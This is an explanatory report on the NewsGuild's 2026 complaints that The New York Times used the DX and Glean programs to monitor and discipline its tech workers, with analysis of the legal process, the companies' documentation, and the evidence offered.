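# The NewsGuild's accusation that The New York Times used AI to monitor its tech workers

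## The filings of May 2026 and what each side says

On May 21, 2026, the NewsGuild of New York, a local union of media workers, filed three complaints against The New York Times Company on behalf of about 700 employees. The union says that managers at the newspaper have used two programs to monitor the performance of individual tech workers without notifying it, and that the company has refused to answer questions about its use of AI. The Times disputes the union's account. One program, DX, reports on software teams' output, efficiency and use of AI tools. The other, Glean, searches a company's internal documents and uses AI to answer questions about them. Two of the complaints are grievances, which are formal claims that the employer broke its contract with the union. The third is an unfair labor practice charge, an accusation that the employer broke federal labor law.

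The union's claim about monitoring remains an allegation, with no ruling or settlement in the public record. The union filed the charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that investigates and rules on such accusations. On June 9, 2026, the NLRB's docket page for the case, *The New York Times Company* (2026), still listed it as open and showed no entry after the charge. The union's list of announcements (NewsGuild of New York, 2026), which was updated into November, had nothing further about the case on November 30. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the list also omits a protest that Times employees held in September, and unions and employers often settle grievances without telling the public.

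### The Tech Guild and the Times Guild

The NewsGuild of New York represents three bargaining units at the Times, groups of employees that each negotiate their own contract. The May filings concern the Tech Guild, the unit of software engineers, designers, product and project managers and data analysts who build the paper's websites and apps. The Times Guild is a larger unit of more than 1,500 editorial, ad sales and support staff, with its own officers. Both units disagreed with the company over AI in the spring of 2026.

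According to the Times Tech Guild's web page *Let's build the future of journalism together*, two employees first talked about forming a union in November 2018, and the group went public on April 12, 2021. Ten days later, management declined to recognize it voluntarily. NewsGuild-CWA, the national parent union, said in *NY Guild files labor charges against NY Times; launches petition campaign* that a strong majority of roughly 650 tech workers had by then signed cards in support, and it accused managers of forbidding staff to show that support. By August, when hundreds of the workers stopped work for half a day, the union had filed at least three unfair labor practice charges, according to Poynter (2021). The workers voted for the union on March 4, 2022, with 83% of votes in favor.

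Bargaining over a first contract began on July 27, 2022, and took more than two years. Fifteen months in, the members walked out for another half day. Fortune (2023) described more than 150 members and supporters outside the Manhattan headquarters, protesting mandatory office days and what they saw as stalling. The members then held a full strike from November 4 to November 11, 2024, the week of the US presidential election, and the two sides held no bargaining sessions during it. A month after the strike, *NYT tech workers win tentative union contract after election week strike* (Peters, 2024) reported a tentative deal with guaranteed wage increases. Members ratified it on December 19, 2024, with 93% in favor.

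The union now says the Times has broken that three-year contract. The gains the Tech Guild lists from it include just cause (the employer must have a fair and proven reason to discipline or dismiss someone), protections concerning generative AI, and a defined procedure for grievances and arbitration. The May 2026 filings came seventeen months after ratification. Because this is the unit's first contract, the two sides have no earlier agreement and little shared practice to show how its clauses should apply to programs like DX and Glean.

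### From the first request to the announcement

The union took legal action after its questions about AI went unanswered. On March 26, 2026, the NewsGuild of New York and the Tech Guild sent the Times an information request, which is a union's formal demand for facts it needs to bargain or to enforce a contract. According to the NewsGuild of New York's announcement, *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), they asked how the company uses AI now, how it used AI in the past, what other uses it is planning or considering, and how all this affects employees and their workflow. They wrote again on April 22 and sent what they called a final notice on May 6. The union counts these as three requests, while the Times refers to one in its public response. The word "notice" suggests that the later letters mainly repeated the first, in which case the company had eight weeks to answer a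 single set of questions before the union filed.

Meanwhile, the Times Guild was campaigning for a new contract. *After Nearly Three Months Since Their Last Contract Expired* (Labrie, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees walked out of the Midtown headquarters for a rally. A photo caption in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) dates the rally to May 20. The NewsGuild of New York filed the two grievances and the charge on behalf of the Tech Guild on Thursday, May 21, and announced them on May 27.

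On the same day, The Verge published *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times*, by Mia Sato, the most detailed account of the accusations so far. Her main source is Benjamin Harnett, a Times software engineer who chairs the Tech Guild's committee on generative AI. Harnett says management introduced DX as a way to improve developers' working lives and to measure the company as a whole. Over the following months, he says, managers began applying its benchmarks to individuals, and they have cited its figures to employees in disciplinary conversations. The Tech Guild believes managers used Glean to write recent disciplinary notices because of the notices' style and format.

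The claim about DX is better supported than the claim about Glean. If managers read DX figures aloud in a disciplinary meeting, the employee and any union representative in the room can testify to it, and a written notice may record it. The claim about Glean is an inference from how a document reads, and a manager filling in a template can produce the same stiff prose. Sato does not reproduce either kind of notice, and the union's announcement describes the grievances but does not include their text. For now the public has only the union's word, mostly through one named employee who holds a union post and works with the kind of code that DX counts.

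Harnett told Sato that the unit believes workers should have a say in how the Times deploys AI. He does not ask the company to give it up. In the union's announcement, he complains about accuracy as much as privacy. He says that AI analysis and proxy metrics (easy counts that stand in for something hard to measure) give a skewed picture of engineering work.

### Two legal routes

A grievance at first involves only the two parties to the contract. The union states which promise it thinks the employer broke, and the company answers. If they cannot agree, the case can go to arbitration, a hearing before a neutral person whose decision binds both sides. The arbitrator mainly decides whether the contract's terms cover what the managers did. Hearings are normally private, and the parties may keep the decision private too.

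An unfair labor practice charge alleges a violation of the National Labor Relations Act. Staff in a regional office of the NLRB, a federal agency, investigate the charge. If they find merit in it and the parties do not settle, the regional director issues a complaint, the agency's formal accusation. An administrative law judge then hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to the board in Washington and then to a federal appeals court. When a union files a charge, the agency has not yet decided anything about it.

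The Tech Guild's charge, case 02-CA-388333, was filed on May 21, 2026, and assigned to the NLRB's Manhattan regional office. The docket lists one allegation, refusal to furnish information, under section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act, which obliges employers to bargain with a union. It does not mention surveillance, performance monitoring or failure to notify. The signed charge may be more detailed, but it is not on the page and must be obtained through a public records request. The listed allegation is consistent with the union's own description, which says the grievances cover monitoring and notice, while the charge concerns the unanswered information requests.

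The accusation that the Times used AI to monitor its tech workers is therefore a contract claim, to be decided in arbitration. Even if the union won everything at the NLRB, the usual remedy for withholding information is an order to hand it over, which would not settle whether managers monitored anyone or whether the contract forbade it. The grievances would also survive a loss at the NLRB. However, the information the union requested, about what AI the company uses and how, is the same information it would want in arbitration.

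The union could have filed a broader charge, because an employer can also violate section 8(a)(5) by changing working conditions without bargaining over them. Sato reports that the union thinks the use of DX and Glean breached requirements to notify and bargain, but the docket lists no such allegation. The union has so far pursued that complaint through the contract.

Sato distinguishes the charge from the grievances, but some press accounts do not. Hoodline (2026), citing the New York Post, describes both as an accusation of AI surveillance and says the Times Guild filed them, when it was the Tech Guild. The Miami Herald's *New York Times union sounds alarm on bosses' AI tactic* identifies the right workers but also treats the charge as part of the monitoring claim, and it dates the filings to "mid-May", while the docket gives May 21. The union made this mistake easy to make. Under the headline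 of its own announcement, it wrote that it had filed both the charge and the grievances over the use of AI to surveil members, and it separated the two only in the paragraphs below.

Neither route is quick. In October 2024 the same union charged the Times with refusing information in another matter. In March 2026 that case, the NLRB's *The New York Times Company* (2024), number 02-CA-352678, was still open and its docket showed only the original charge, though the NLRB warns that its dockets do not list every action in a case. Even charges that move forward can take more than a year to produce a complaint. The NewsGuild of New York filed one against the New York television station WPIX on June 29, 2022, also accusing it of withholding information, and the same regional office issued its complaint sixteen months later, on October 26, 2023, according to Judge Lauren Esposito's decision in the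 case. A charge from May 2026 could easily show no visible movement until the autumn of 2027, whatever its merits.

### The company's answer

The Times has replied publicly with a two-sentence statement, which Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms* prints in full. The company says that it disagrees with "the characterizations made in the grievance" and will respond through its normal contractual process. It also says that it will answer the request for information "in due course," as it has done with more than 80 other Guild requests in recent years. Sato received the same statement from Danielle Rhoades Ha, a Times spokesperson, but the Times did not respond to Sato's specific questions about how it uses DX and Glean.

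The first sentence of the statement leaves open whether managers applied DX to individuals. The Times could "disagree with the characterizations" because they never did, or because they did and it regards this as ordinary supervision that the contract allows. The first defense would depend on evidence about what happened in particular meetings, the second on how to read the contract. The Times has not said publicly which it will make, and it has neither confirmed nor denied that DX figures came up in disciplinary conversations. Employers commonly say little while a grievance is pending, so the brevity of the statement is not a sign of guilt.

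The two sides disagree less about the facts of the information request than their language suggests. The company's promise to respond in due course implies that by late May it had not fully answered a request first made on March 26. The union calls this a refusal, while the Times says it will respond and cites its record as a reason to trust it. The figure of 80 requests is hard to weigh because the company does not say how long its answers took, how complete they were, or how many of the requests came from the Tech Guild.

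In February 2026 the Times Guild's bargaining committee told members that management had replied to its own requests about AI, the use of badge swipes to enforce office attendance, and the exclusion from the unit of staff at The Athletic, the sports site that the Times owns. According to the committee's newsletter, quoted in Fox Business' *NewsGuild battles New York Times over hybrid work*, management declined to give details on nearly every point and called the questions "overly broad," "speculative," "unduly burdensome" and "not relevant." The replies are publicly known only through the union's account. If that account is right, the company could truthfully say it had answered the requests, while the union could call the same replies a refusal.

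### The Times Guild's contract talks

The Times Guild has been negotiating since January 2026, and its previous contract expired on February 28. Labrie lists its five priorities as raises that keep up with the cost of living, affordable health care, guaranteed hybrid work, limits on AI, and expansion of the unit across the newspaper. The company blames the union for the slow pace. Around the time of the May rally, a spokesperson told Fox News that the union had not replied to the company's wage proposals in 225 days. That would date the proposals to early October 2025, before the talks began in January by Labrie's account.

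The Times Guild wants a human behind any AI tool in use, labels on journalism made with AI, and a share of the money when the company licenses its archive for training AI models. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that it also wants reporters to have the right to remove their byline from a piece if someone used AI on it without their knowledge. According to Isaac Aronow, an editor on the bargaining committee, management struck out or altered most of these proposals at the April 27 session. CJR's sources say the company also made its own proposals, including a ban on digital replicas of reporters without their consent and provisions that addressed concerns about AI in performance reviews. CJR does not give the wording of the performance review provisions, but they show that the use of AI to evaluate staff had already come up in one set of Times contract talks a few weeks before the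 Tech Guild's grievances.

The two units' disputes overlap most directly in the AI language of the Tech Guild's contract. According to *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, NewsGuild-CWA's interview with Aronow, the Times Guild put forward its AI proposal at the first session, and management returned it at the second with everything crossed out and the Tech Guild's language in its place. That language would set up a committee to discuss AI. Aronow says colleagues who work under it had told the Times Guild that it does not meet their concerns, because it does not require the union's agreement and lacks strict enforcement. This criticism is awkward for the Tech Guild, whose website lists generative AI protections among its wins. It may also help explain why, as Sato reports, the union invokes other parts of the contract against DX and Glean, including those on privacy and monitoring,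 job descriptions, and notice. Aronow also says management is pushing hard for journalists to use Glean, so the Times Guild, the larger unit, has its own stake in what the program can do.

Marc Lacey, one of the paper's managing editors, told the same interviewer in a written reply that the Times favors safeguards and already has public principles on AI, but thinks it "imprudent" to add restrictions to a contract while the technology is changing so fast. Jim Luttrell, who chairs the Times Guild, gave Fox News a similar account, saying that management agrees about what the protections should be but does not want them in the contract. The company can revise its own principles whenever it likes, and a union cannot take a breach of them to arbitration unless the contract allows it. The Tech Guild can bring its grievances because it has a contract, and the outcome will depend on what that contract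 covers.

The union said in its May 27 announcement that it had filed a separate charge for the Times Guild because the company had also refused that unit's requests for information about AI. This may be the second NLRB case from the same week, the NLRB's *The New York Times Company* (2026), case 02-CA-387872, which the union filed on May 19. The docket lists bad-faith bargaining and coercive rules. It does not list refusal to provide information, which the agency labels as a separate allegation, or name the bargaining unit. The information dispute may be part of the bad-faith bargaining claim, or the case may concern a different matter. The case was open on May 31.

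The talks had produced no contract by the autumn. On September 17, members of the Times Guild protested over health care costs and AI at the company's 175th anniversary gala in Manhattan, handing out fliers while a billboard truck displayed their messages nearby (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*). Five days later, the union wrote to top executives to complain that a police officer had warned protesters they could face arrest if they entered a restricted area, and it accused management of trying to silence them (Katz, 2026, *NYT Guild Says Staffers Were Warned They Could Be Arrested*). The last dated report on the substance of the talks, from September 26, names the same two sticking points (Phillips, 2026, *Picket Sign of the Week*). On November 30, the union's list of announcements still showed no deal. This omission is stronger evidence than the omission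 of the grievances, because the NewsGuild of New York had used the list that year to announce new contracts at Fortune, Sports Illustrated, TIME, ProPublica and Forbes, and would be unlikely to leave out one for 1,500 people at the Times.

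## What DX measures, and when measurement becomes surveillance

The Tech Guild's complaint about monitoring rests mainly on DX, a program made by a company of the same name that the software firm Atlassian owns. What a manager can learn from DX depends on how the employer has set it up, and the Times has not published its settings. DX's documentation therefore shows what the program can do, but not what managers at the Times did with it.

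### From events to scores

An employer first connects DX to the tools its engineers already use. DX's *Concepts*, a glossary for new customers, lists GitHub and GitLab for storing code, Jira for tracking tasks, PagerDuty for handling outages, and the systems that test and release software. DX then matches each person's accounts across these tools, usually by email address, and places the person in a hierarchy of teams that mirrors the company's organization chart. It also records attributes such as seniority, location and level of AI use. The data includes names from the start, and DX calculates team averages from these individual records.

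Most of those records are events with an author and a time. DX imports deployments (releases of new code), issues (tasks and bug reports), and above all pull requests from GitHub. A pull request is a change to shared code that an engineer proposes and colleagues review before someone merges it. DX can therefore record that an engineer opened a pull request on Monday, a colleague reviewed it on Wednesday, and someone merged it into the shared code on Thursday. According to DX's *GitHub* setup page, DX does not read the source code.

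The other main source is a survey, which DX calls a snapshot. Most companies run it every quarter, and developers get it through Slack or Teams and take five to ten minutes to answer. They rate things such as documentation and how easy it is to release software, and vote on what slows them down most. DX's Developer Experience Index is the mean of the scores on 14 standard questions of this kind. Because the questions are about working conditions, a low index reflects on the employer more than on the person answering.

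DX combines the two sources in a framework called the Core 4. As DX explains in its guide to the framework, an employer can calculate most of the four scores from either surveys or system records:

- Speed is the number of pull requests merged per engineer per week.
- Effectiveness is the survey index, and has no version based on system records.
- Quality is either the share of releases that cause problems, as developers report it, or the share of pull requests that fix bugs.
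- Impact is the share of time, or of pull requests, that goes into new features.

The speed score matters most in this dispute. DX's *PR throughput* page defines it as merged pull requests divided by the number of contributing engineers, so a team of eight that merges 24 pull requests in a week has a throughput of 3. DX excludes bots and counts people as developers only if they have opened at least one pull request and nobody has marked them as non-developers. Someone who changes teams in mid-January counts as half a developer on each team for that month. For a single engineer who stays on one team, the divisor is one, so the score is that engineer's own count of merged pull requests. The Tech Guild also represents designers, product managers and data analysts, many of whom presumably open few or no pull requests, so this part of the dispute mainly concerns its engineers.

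### What DX compares the scores with

A score of 3 means little on its own, so DX sells comparisons with other companies. It groups companies by industry, size and type of work, using data from its customers and from research panels. DX said in 2025 that each new group covered at least 30,000 people "and/or" 200 organizations. The financial services group met only the first threshold, with more than 120,000 people but just over 50 companies. DX's *Benchmarks* page shows the median, the top quarter and the top tenth for each group, and DX recommends the top quarter as a target for most organizations. The customer's administrators choose which group and which of these levels appear by default, and users can switch to another group.

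Customers can also request a custom group of companies to compare themselves with. In March 2026, Watkins announced in *Introducing custom benchmarks in DX* that DX would assemble sets of at least ten peer companies and never disclose their names. An employee who fell short of such a benchmark could not check whether those companies do similar work.

"Industry standard" can therefore mean several numbers. DX's *Core 4 Benchmarks* page lists figures from about 3 to 5 pull requests per engineer per week, depending on the company and the level. In a late 2025 report on AI use, DX found medians of 2.3 a week among developers who used AI daily and 1.4 among those who did not use it, in a sample of more than 51,000. Harnett, the chair of the Tech Guild's AI committee, describes managers telling someone that one pull request is "25 percent below industry standard," but he does not say which benchmark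 they used.

The benchmarks also change over time. Fu (2026), in *2026 DX benchmarks are now available*, reports that the pull-request benchmark rose by nearly 20% in a year, with noticeable increases after Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February. An engineer whose output stays the same can fall below the benchmark because engineers elsewhere have started using better AI tools. The update came out in July, after the grievances, and customers can keep the 2025 figures, but the problem would arise at any employer that judges individuals by such a benchmark. Fu also describes the benchmarks as a way for an engineering organization to compare itself with similar companies, which is a different task from rating individual engineers.

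### What DX advises about individuals

DX's own advice on this point is inconsistent. In its article introducing the Core 4, DX warns that measuring pull requests per engineer "requires caution." It says companies that use the figure should balance it with others such as the survey index, attach no targets or rewards to it, and introduce it in a way that prevents abuse. It also advises them to tell everyone in the organization how they collect the metrics and how they will use them. In the framework's summary table, DX marks the measure "Not at individual level."

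In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, the programmer Kent Beck interviewed DX's chief executive, Abi Noda, and raised the worry about misuse. DX paid for the interview. Noda said companies should never measure pull requests per engineer at the individual level, and that DX builds this rule into its product. He compared benchmarks to the reference ranges on a blood test, which a patient needs a doctor to interpret.

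Yet the product's help pages include instructions for rating individuals. On a page about performance assessment, DX first quotes researchers who oppose the practice, among them Ciera Jaspan of Google, who warns that tracking individuals can hurt morale and so lower productivity overall. It then says that using the data this way can be appropriate if the employer takes great care, and explains how to do it. A manager exports the figures "by contributor" to a spreadsheet, adds information such as salary and colleagues' ratings, converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, and takes a weighted average. DX calls the result a Performance Index:

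Performance Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a person's score on one measure, and each w is that measure's weight. The weights add up to 1. DX suggests giving colleagues' ratings a weight of at least 0.25. Other suggested inputs include code reviews, support tickets, outages handled and job interviews conducted, with Slack messages and use of AI as optional additions. DX tells employers to compare people only with others in similar roles and to leave decisions to human judgment.

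It also tells them to restrict the reports to upper management, because developers who know about the ratings may start gaming them. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to tell everyone how the company will use the metrics. Secrecy may keep the numbers accurate for a while, but it prevents employees from pointing out mistakes in them. For example, a developer who scored low after spending a month helping a new colleague can't explain the score if they don't know about it.

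A disciplinary case based on one pull-request count and an industry benchmark would go against all of this advice, including the permissive page. That would help the union argue that the practice is unfair, but it would not show a breach of contract, because DX's guidance is not part of the Times's agreement with the union.

### The reported change at the Times

In Sato's article in The Verge, Harnett says management introduced the program to measure the company as a whole and later applied it to individuals. He accepts that staff could have expected the data to help them understand how they were doing, but he objects to its present use, which he says amounts to "a de facto quota."

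DX's documentation makes the reported change plausible, because it would have required no new data. The June 2026 version of *Individual contributor metrics*, a DX help page on privacy settings, lists several reports that can show named people, including a work log and reports on their AI adoption and its cost. The employer decides who can open them, with options ranging from everyone, through administrators and team leads, to nobody. DX's *Dashboard* page says that individual metrics appear beside team metrics by default, and an older help page gives "Everyone" as the default audience for individual data.

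If the Times kept such defaults, individual figures were available from the first day, and "company-wide" described management's stated purpose rather than a limit in the software. The company could then say that it had hidden nothing, and the union could reply that the stated purpose was its members' only protection. The Times may instead have hidden individual figures at first and shown them later. An employer that selects "nobody" has to ask DX's support staff to reverse the choice, so a change from that setting would probably have left a written request. Neither side has said publicly which happened.

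### Monitoring, surveillance and four uses of the same data

Monitoring is the regular collection of information about how a server, a team or a person is working. Surveillance is the monitoring of identifiable people, by or for someone with power over them, to check or control what they do. A camera above a shop's till is surveillance even if the cashier can see it. Surveillance isn't necessarily wrong, though the union plainly uses the word as an accusation.

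Many people would reserve the word "surveillance" for more intrusive methods. Arria (2026), in *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers*, mentions employers that track mouse movements and keystroke frequency. DX mostly counts work that engineers have submitted, which is a reason to see it as milder. But employers can also use measurements of output to control workers. Arria cites a 2015 investigation by the journalist Esther Kaplan, who found UPS drivers speeding and misdelivering packages to meet quotas that the company enforced through monitoring. Harnett says DX has also become a quota.

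The table applies these definitions to four ways of using a pull-request count.

| Use | Who is identifiable | Who sees the figure | Purpose | Whether staff know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team average | Nobody, if the group is large enough | The team and its managers | Finding delays, planning work | Usually |
| Named person's dashboard | One engineer | The engineer alone, team leads or everyone, depending on settings | Open | Yes, if they can see it too |
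| Benchmark in coaching | One engineer | The engineer and a manager | Helping the engineer | Yes, once the manager raises it |
| Same benchmark in discipline | One engineer | The engineer, managers and perhaps a union representative | Deciding on a penalty | Perhaps only at the meeting |

A team average is a form of monitoring but ordinarily not surveillance, because managers need to know whether releases are slowing down and can find out without judging anybody. The exception is a group so small that its average reveals one person's work. Another version of DX's *Individual contributor metrics* gives the example of a ten-person team with a single back-end developer, where filtering for back-end work would turn the team's figure into that person's. DX offers some customers a setting that hides figures for groups of fewer than three. The setting also blocks the standard individual reports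 for everyone, including administrators. An employer could therefore keep DX's team reports and give up most of what the Tech Guild objects to, although the setting does not automatically cover custom database queries.

When a dashboard tracks a named person, who sees it matters most. An engineer who privately checks their own review times and merged pull requests is using it like a step counter. If a team lead opens the same page every Monday to see who is falling behind, that is surveillance under the definition above. Colleagues can already see on GitHub who wrote each pull request, so the employer's best reply is that the information was never private. But compiling a person's history by hand takes effort, and few managers would do it every week for a whole team, whereas DX makes the comparison routine.

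Coaching gives employers a better case for looking at individuals. Suppose a manager notices that one engineer merges fewer pull requests than the benchmark, asks why, and learns that each one waits four days for a review. The manager can then fix the delay, which isn't the engineer's fault. A manager who ignored such problems would be neglecting the job. Whether this counts as surveillance depends on whether the engineer can safely ignore the manager's advice. The coaching is a form of control if a low number the next month would bring a warning.

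Using the benchmark in discipline clearly fits the definition of surveillance, even though the number and the calculation are the same as in coaching. Employers can still defend it as ordinary management, because they are entitled to judge the work they pay for and an employee can challenge a stated figure more easily than a manager's vague impression. Reading the figure aloud is also more open than the confidential index DX describes. This defense works best when the figure is one of several pieces of evidence and employees knew beforehand that it would count. Harnett says people are "suddenly" hearing these numbers, which suggests they did not know.

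It is hard to prevent managers from moving from coaching to discipline because the data remain available after their first use. A manager who uses a figure to help an engineer in March can use it against the same engineer in May. Employees therefore have reason to be wary of even helpful uses unless the employer has made a binding commitment to limit how it uses the data. If Harnett's account is accurate, "surveillance" is a fair word for what managers did in those meetings. Calling DX's team reports surveillance would be an exaggeration, and the union has not shown how many employees the disciplinary use affected.

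### Whether it is AI surveillance

The union's announcement describes DX and Glean as AI programs. The label fits Glean, which uses AI to answer questions, but only partly fits DX, which counts events, uses AI models to analyze some of them, and measures how much employees use AI.

Counting events takes no AI. Employers could have tallied someone's merged pull requests with a simple database query long before today's AI models existed. The only figure Sato quotes from a disciplinary meeting is such a count, and the benchmark beside it is ordinary statistics.

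Other parts of DX do rely on AI models. DX's *TrueThroughput* uses AI to weight each pull request by complexity, so that a large redesign counts for more than a corrected typo. When an employer bases the quality and impact scores on system records, AI sorts the pull requests into bug fixes, new features and other work. In a 2026 announcement, Atlassian described a chat function that lets managers ask questions about DX's data in plain language. DX's privacy settings let an employer decide whether the answers may include data about individuals. Atlassian also described a feature in which an AI coding agent rates each working session, including whether the developer gave it helpful feedback. This feature uses a model to assess something a person did, even if the stated purpose is to improve the agents.

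If managers at the Times used any of these functions to judge an employee, the phrase "AI surveillance" would be literally correct, but there is no public evidence that they did. According to DX's documentation, the dashboard is available only to customers that have enabled the program's AI functions. If the figures in the disciplinary meetings came from the dashboard, the Times had those functions switched on, but that would not prove that anyone used them to assess a person.

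DX can measure employees' use of AI by simple counting, which doesn't itself require AI. Epstein explains in *How to implement the AI Measurement Framework in DX* that the program sorts developers into groups with no, light, moderate or heavy use and has a separate view of "power users." An optional add-on, which employers install on developers' own machines, records how much of the code they submit came from AI and, for many tools, how many tokens each session used. Tokens are the small units of text that AI companies use to measure usage and set prices. The add-on can also store the text of a developer's exchanges with an AI agent, though this is off by default.

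DX's *AI Code Insights*, the main help page for the add-on, says that its purpose is to "measure code authorship, not monitor developers." DX's *Security and privacy* page adds that the add-on does not record keystrokes, screens or browsing, and that its figures do not measure employee performance. It recommends looking at patterns across teams, and putting the purpose and who will have access in writing before installation. Only some of these sensible limits are built into the software. The add-on sends DX the developer's email address along with the session data, and DX, in its recipe for rating individuals, suggests that companies with official AI mandates consider including AI use. The employer therefore largely determines whether the add-on monitors developers.

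Harnett also told Sato that tracking employees' tokens, or how often they use AI, pressures them to use it more and distracts them from doing good work. He did not say that the Times had disciplined anyone for using too little AI. It is not publicly known whether the company has installed the add-on.

Whether DX's counts are called AI matters less for fairness than for enforcement. An engineer who receives a warning over a misleading number is no better off if the number came from a simple query rather than AI. But a rule that applies only to AI might not cover a pull-request count, while a rule about privacy or monitoring could. The union's request for information has the same gap because it asks only about AI. If the Times regards DX's counts as the output of ordinary software, it could answer that request truthfully and leave out the figures that managers are said to have read aloud.

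## What Glean could reveal about an employee

The union makes three claims about Glean, the document search program. The first is that managers could use it to look into a named person's work, which the maker's own documentation supports. There is little public evidence for the other two, that Times managers have done this and that they used Glean to write disciplinary notices.

### From a question to an answer

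An employer first connects Glean to the systems where staff keep their work, such as wikis, code repositories, shared documents and email. Glean copies the contents into an index so it can search them without opening every file. According to Glean's *Google Drive overview*, the program uses an account that can act as any user in the company, so it can index employees' individual drives as well as shared ones. It checks for changes every ten minutes. From GitHub, it copies pull requests, the lines each one changed, and the reviews and comments on them, according to Glean's *GitHub Cloud* page. For email, Glean's *Gmail overview* gives a default of only about six months of messages, without attachments.

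Glean also copies each document's permissions, the list of people who may open it. When someone types a question, the program checks who is asking and searches the index for relevant passages that this person may open. It sends those passages to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. According to Glean's *Core security principles*, a document the person cannot open in the original system cannot appear in the results or inform the answer. GitLab, a software company that uses Glean, tells staff in its *Glean End User Guide* that two colleagues can therefore get different answers to the same question.

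The protection is weaker once somebody shares a conversation. Everyone who receives it can read the answer, even if they could not open the documents it draws on. In a team chat, once Glean has read a document for one participant, the full text stays available for answering the others' follow-up questions. If a director with wide access asks about an engineer and shares the chat with the engineer's team lead, the team lead may learn things their own search would not have found.

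### An illustration

This example is invented and does not describe anyone at the Times. Owen manages Ruth, a software engineer at a company that has connected GitHub, Google Drive and Gmail to Glean. In April he asks Glean what Ruth contributed from January to March.

| Ruth's work | Can Glean use it to answer Owen? |
|---|---|
| A pull request in a repository Owen has access to | Yes, with its reviews and comments |
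| A pull request in a private repository he has no access to | No |
| An unfinished design document she shared with him by name | Yes |
| A draft that anyone at the company can open with the link | Only in some cases |
| A draft she has shared with nobody | No |
| A comment in the margin of a Google document | Probably not |
| An email to a colleague | No, unless Owen also received it or has access to her mailbox |
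| A video call in which she helped a colleague find a bug | No, unless someone wrote about it |

Owen could open the draft with the company-wide link if he had the address, but Glean normally leaves such files out of search results, according to its *Permissions* page for Google Drive. The exceptions include files he has opened before, files whose sharing settings make them findable, and files that someone has linked to in a Slack channel he belongs to, though employers can switch off the Slack exception. If it is on and Ruth posts a rough draft in her team's channel to ask for advice, Glean can retrieve the draft weeks later as evidence when Owen asks about her performance.

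Harnett told Sato he had a similar worry: a manager could ask Glean about his performance and get an answer that drew on a draft about a feature he was still building, or a comment he had left in a file. The draft is a realistic example. Whether Glean could use the comment depends on where he left it. Glean indexes comments on pull requests, but GitLab tells its staff that comments in Google documents are not part of the searchable text. That could change, because Glean's connection to Google Drive allows it to read those comments.

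Even if Owen had wide access and Glean described every document correctly, it could miss a good part of Ruth's work that quarter. Suppose she spent much of February on calls with a new colleague, tracing a fault. The colleague then fixed it, so the pull request carries the colleague's name. Suppose she also talked a designer out of a feature that would have slowed the site down. Nobody built the feature, so there is nothing to index.

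### Whether managers could do this, and whether they did

Glean promotes uses close to Owen's. Its *Engineering self-evaluation* is an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, designed for engineers writing their own reviews. It collects an engineer's projects from GitHub, Jira, Slack, Microsoft Teams and Google Drive, describes the person's role and impact in each, and adds figures such as average pull requests per week. Glean's *Summarize peer feedback* is a ready-made prompt for managers preparing an employee's performance review. It matches colleagues' comments to the expectations of the job and includes direct quotations. *Glean Agents*, an entry in the independent AI Agent Index, also lists performance reviews among the advertised uses.

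An employer can forbid such uses. GitLab tells its staff that Glean is not a performance-monitoring tool and that the company does not use it to introduce new ways of evaluating them. But this is one employer's promise. The permission check would not stop Owen, because it depends on who is asking, regardless of their reason.

The public evidence that managers at the Times actually use Glean on employees is much weaker. Harnett's example describes what a manager could do. He also told Sato that the way managers are using DX and Glean amounts to surveillance, which implies that they do use Glean on employees, but her article contains no example of a manager's question or the answer. The NewsGuild of New York's announcement refers to "AI programs" without naming DX or Glean. The lack of examples does not count for much against the union, since an employee would not normally learn that a manager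 had asked Glean about them.

Glean also logs what employees do in the program. According to Glean's *Data dictionary*, this logging is on by default and helps employers measure how much staff use the program. Glean's *Event schemas* shows that the record of a search can include the person's email address, department and exact words, though a "scrubbed" mode leaves those details out. An administrator with access to full logs could see that an engineer had looked up the sick-leave policy or the union contract. The union has not publicly accused the Times of using the logs this way.

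An employer has a good argument for the tool. All staff can use it to find a forgotten document or to make the case for their own promotion. Managers could already read everything it shows them, and they have always gathered such material for reviews. Explain Analyze's blog post *Why You Should Use an Agent to Assist with Quarterly Reviews* puts the time for a review at one to three hours per employee, most of it spent collecting and cross-checking. A manager who relies on memory may forget work from months earlier.

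This argument is strongest for finished work, which employees expect their managers to see, and weaker for drafts and passing remarks. Someone who shares a rough plan with a manager expects the manager to read it as one, but Glean, like DX, makes it easy to go back over old work routinely. Employees may respond by keeping drafts private, which would make Glean less useful to everyone else.

### Who or what wrote the disciplinary notices

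The Tech Guild's claim about the disciplinary notices rests on their style and format. People who use chatbots a lot can often recognize unedited AI prose, so the union may be right that an AI model helped write the notices. But style is poor evidence of which product a manager used. The AI Agent Index reports that Glean appears to run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A manager who pasted notes into any of those chatbots could get similar prose. The index also found no sign that Glean requires customers to label its output as AI-generated, so a notice without a label could still have come from Glean.

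Some personnel offices encourage managers to write with AI. UNC Charlotte's *Appraisal Evalution Prompts* (2026) gives the university's supervisors ready-made chatbot prompts, including a request for a "factual, balanced tone."

A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose managers drafted 20 out of 100 notices with Glean, and 90% of those 20 have the suspicious style. Suppose 45% of the other 80 have it too, because managers used another chatbot or a template. Then 18 Glean notices and 36 others look suspicious, and the chance that a suspicious-looking notice came from Glean is

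18 / (18 + 36) = 1/3.

The style raises the probability from one in five to one in three, but the notice still more likely came from somewhere else. A feature that few other notices would have, such as a leftover link in Glean's own format, would be far better evidence. Sato does not report which features the union noticed.

Proof that Glean wrote a notice would not show whether it also gathered the facts in it. A manager might have supplied all the facts and used Glean only to write the letter, which would not be monitoring. Another manager might have used Glean to search an engineer's documents and then written the notice by hand, in which case its style would show no sign of AI.

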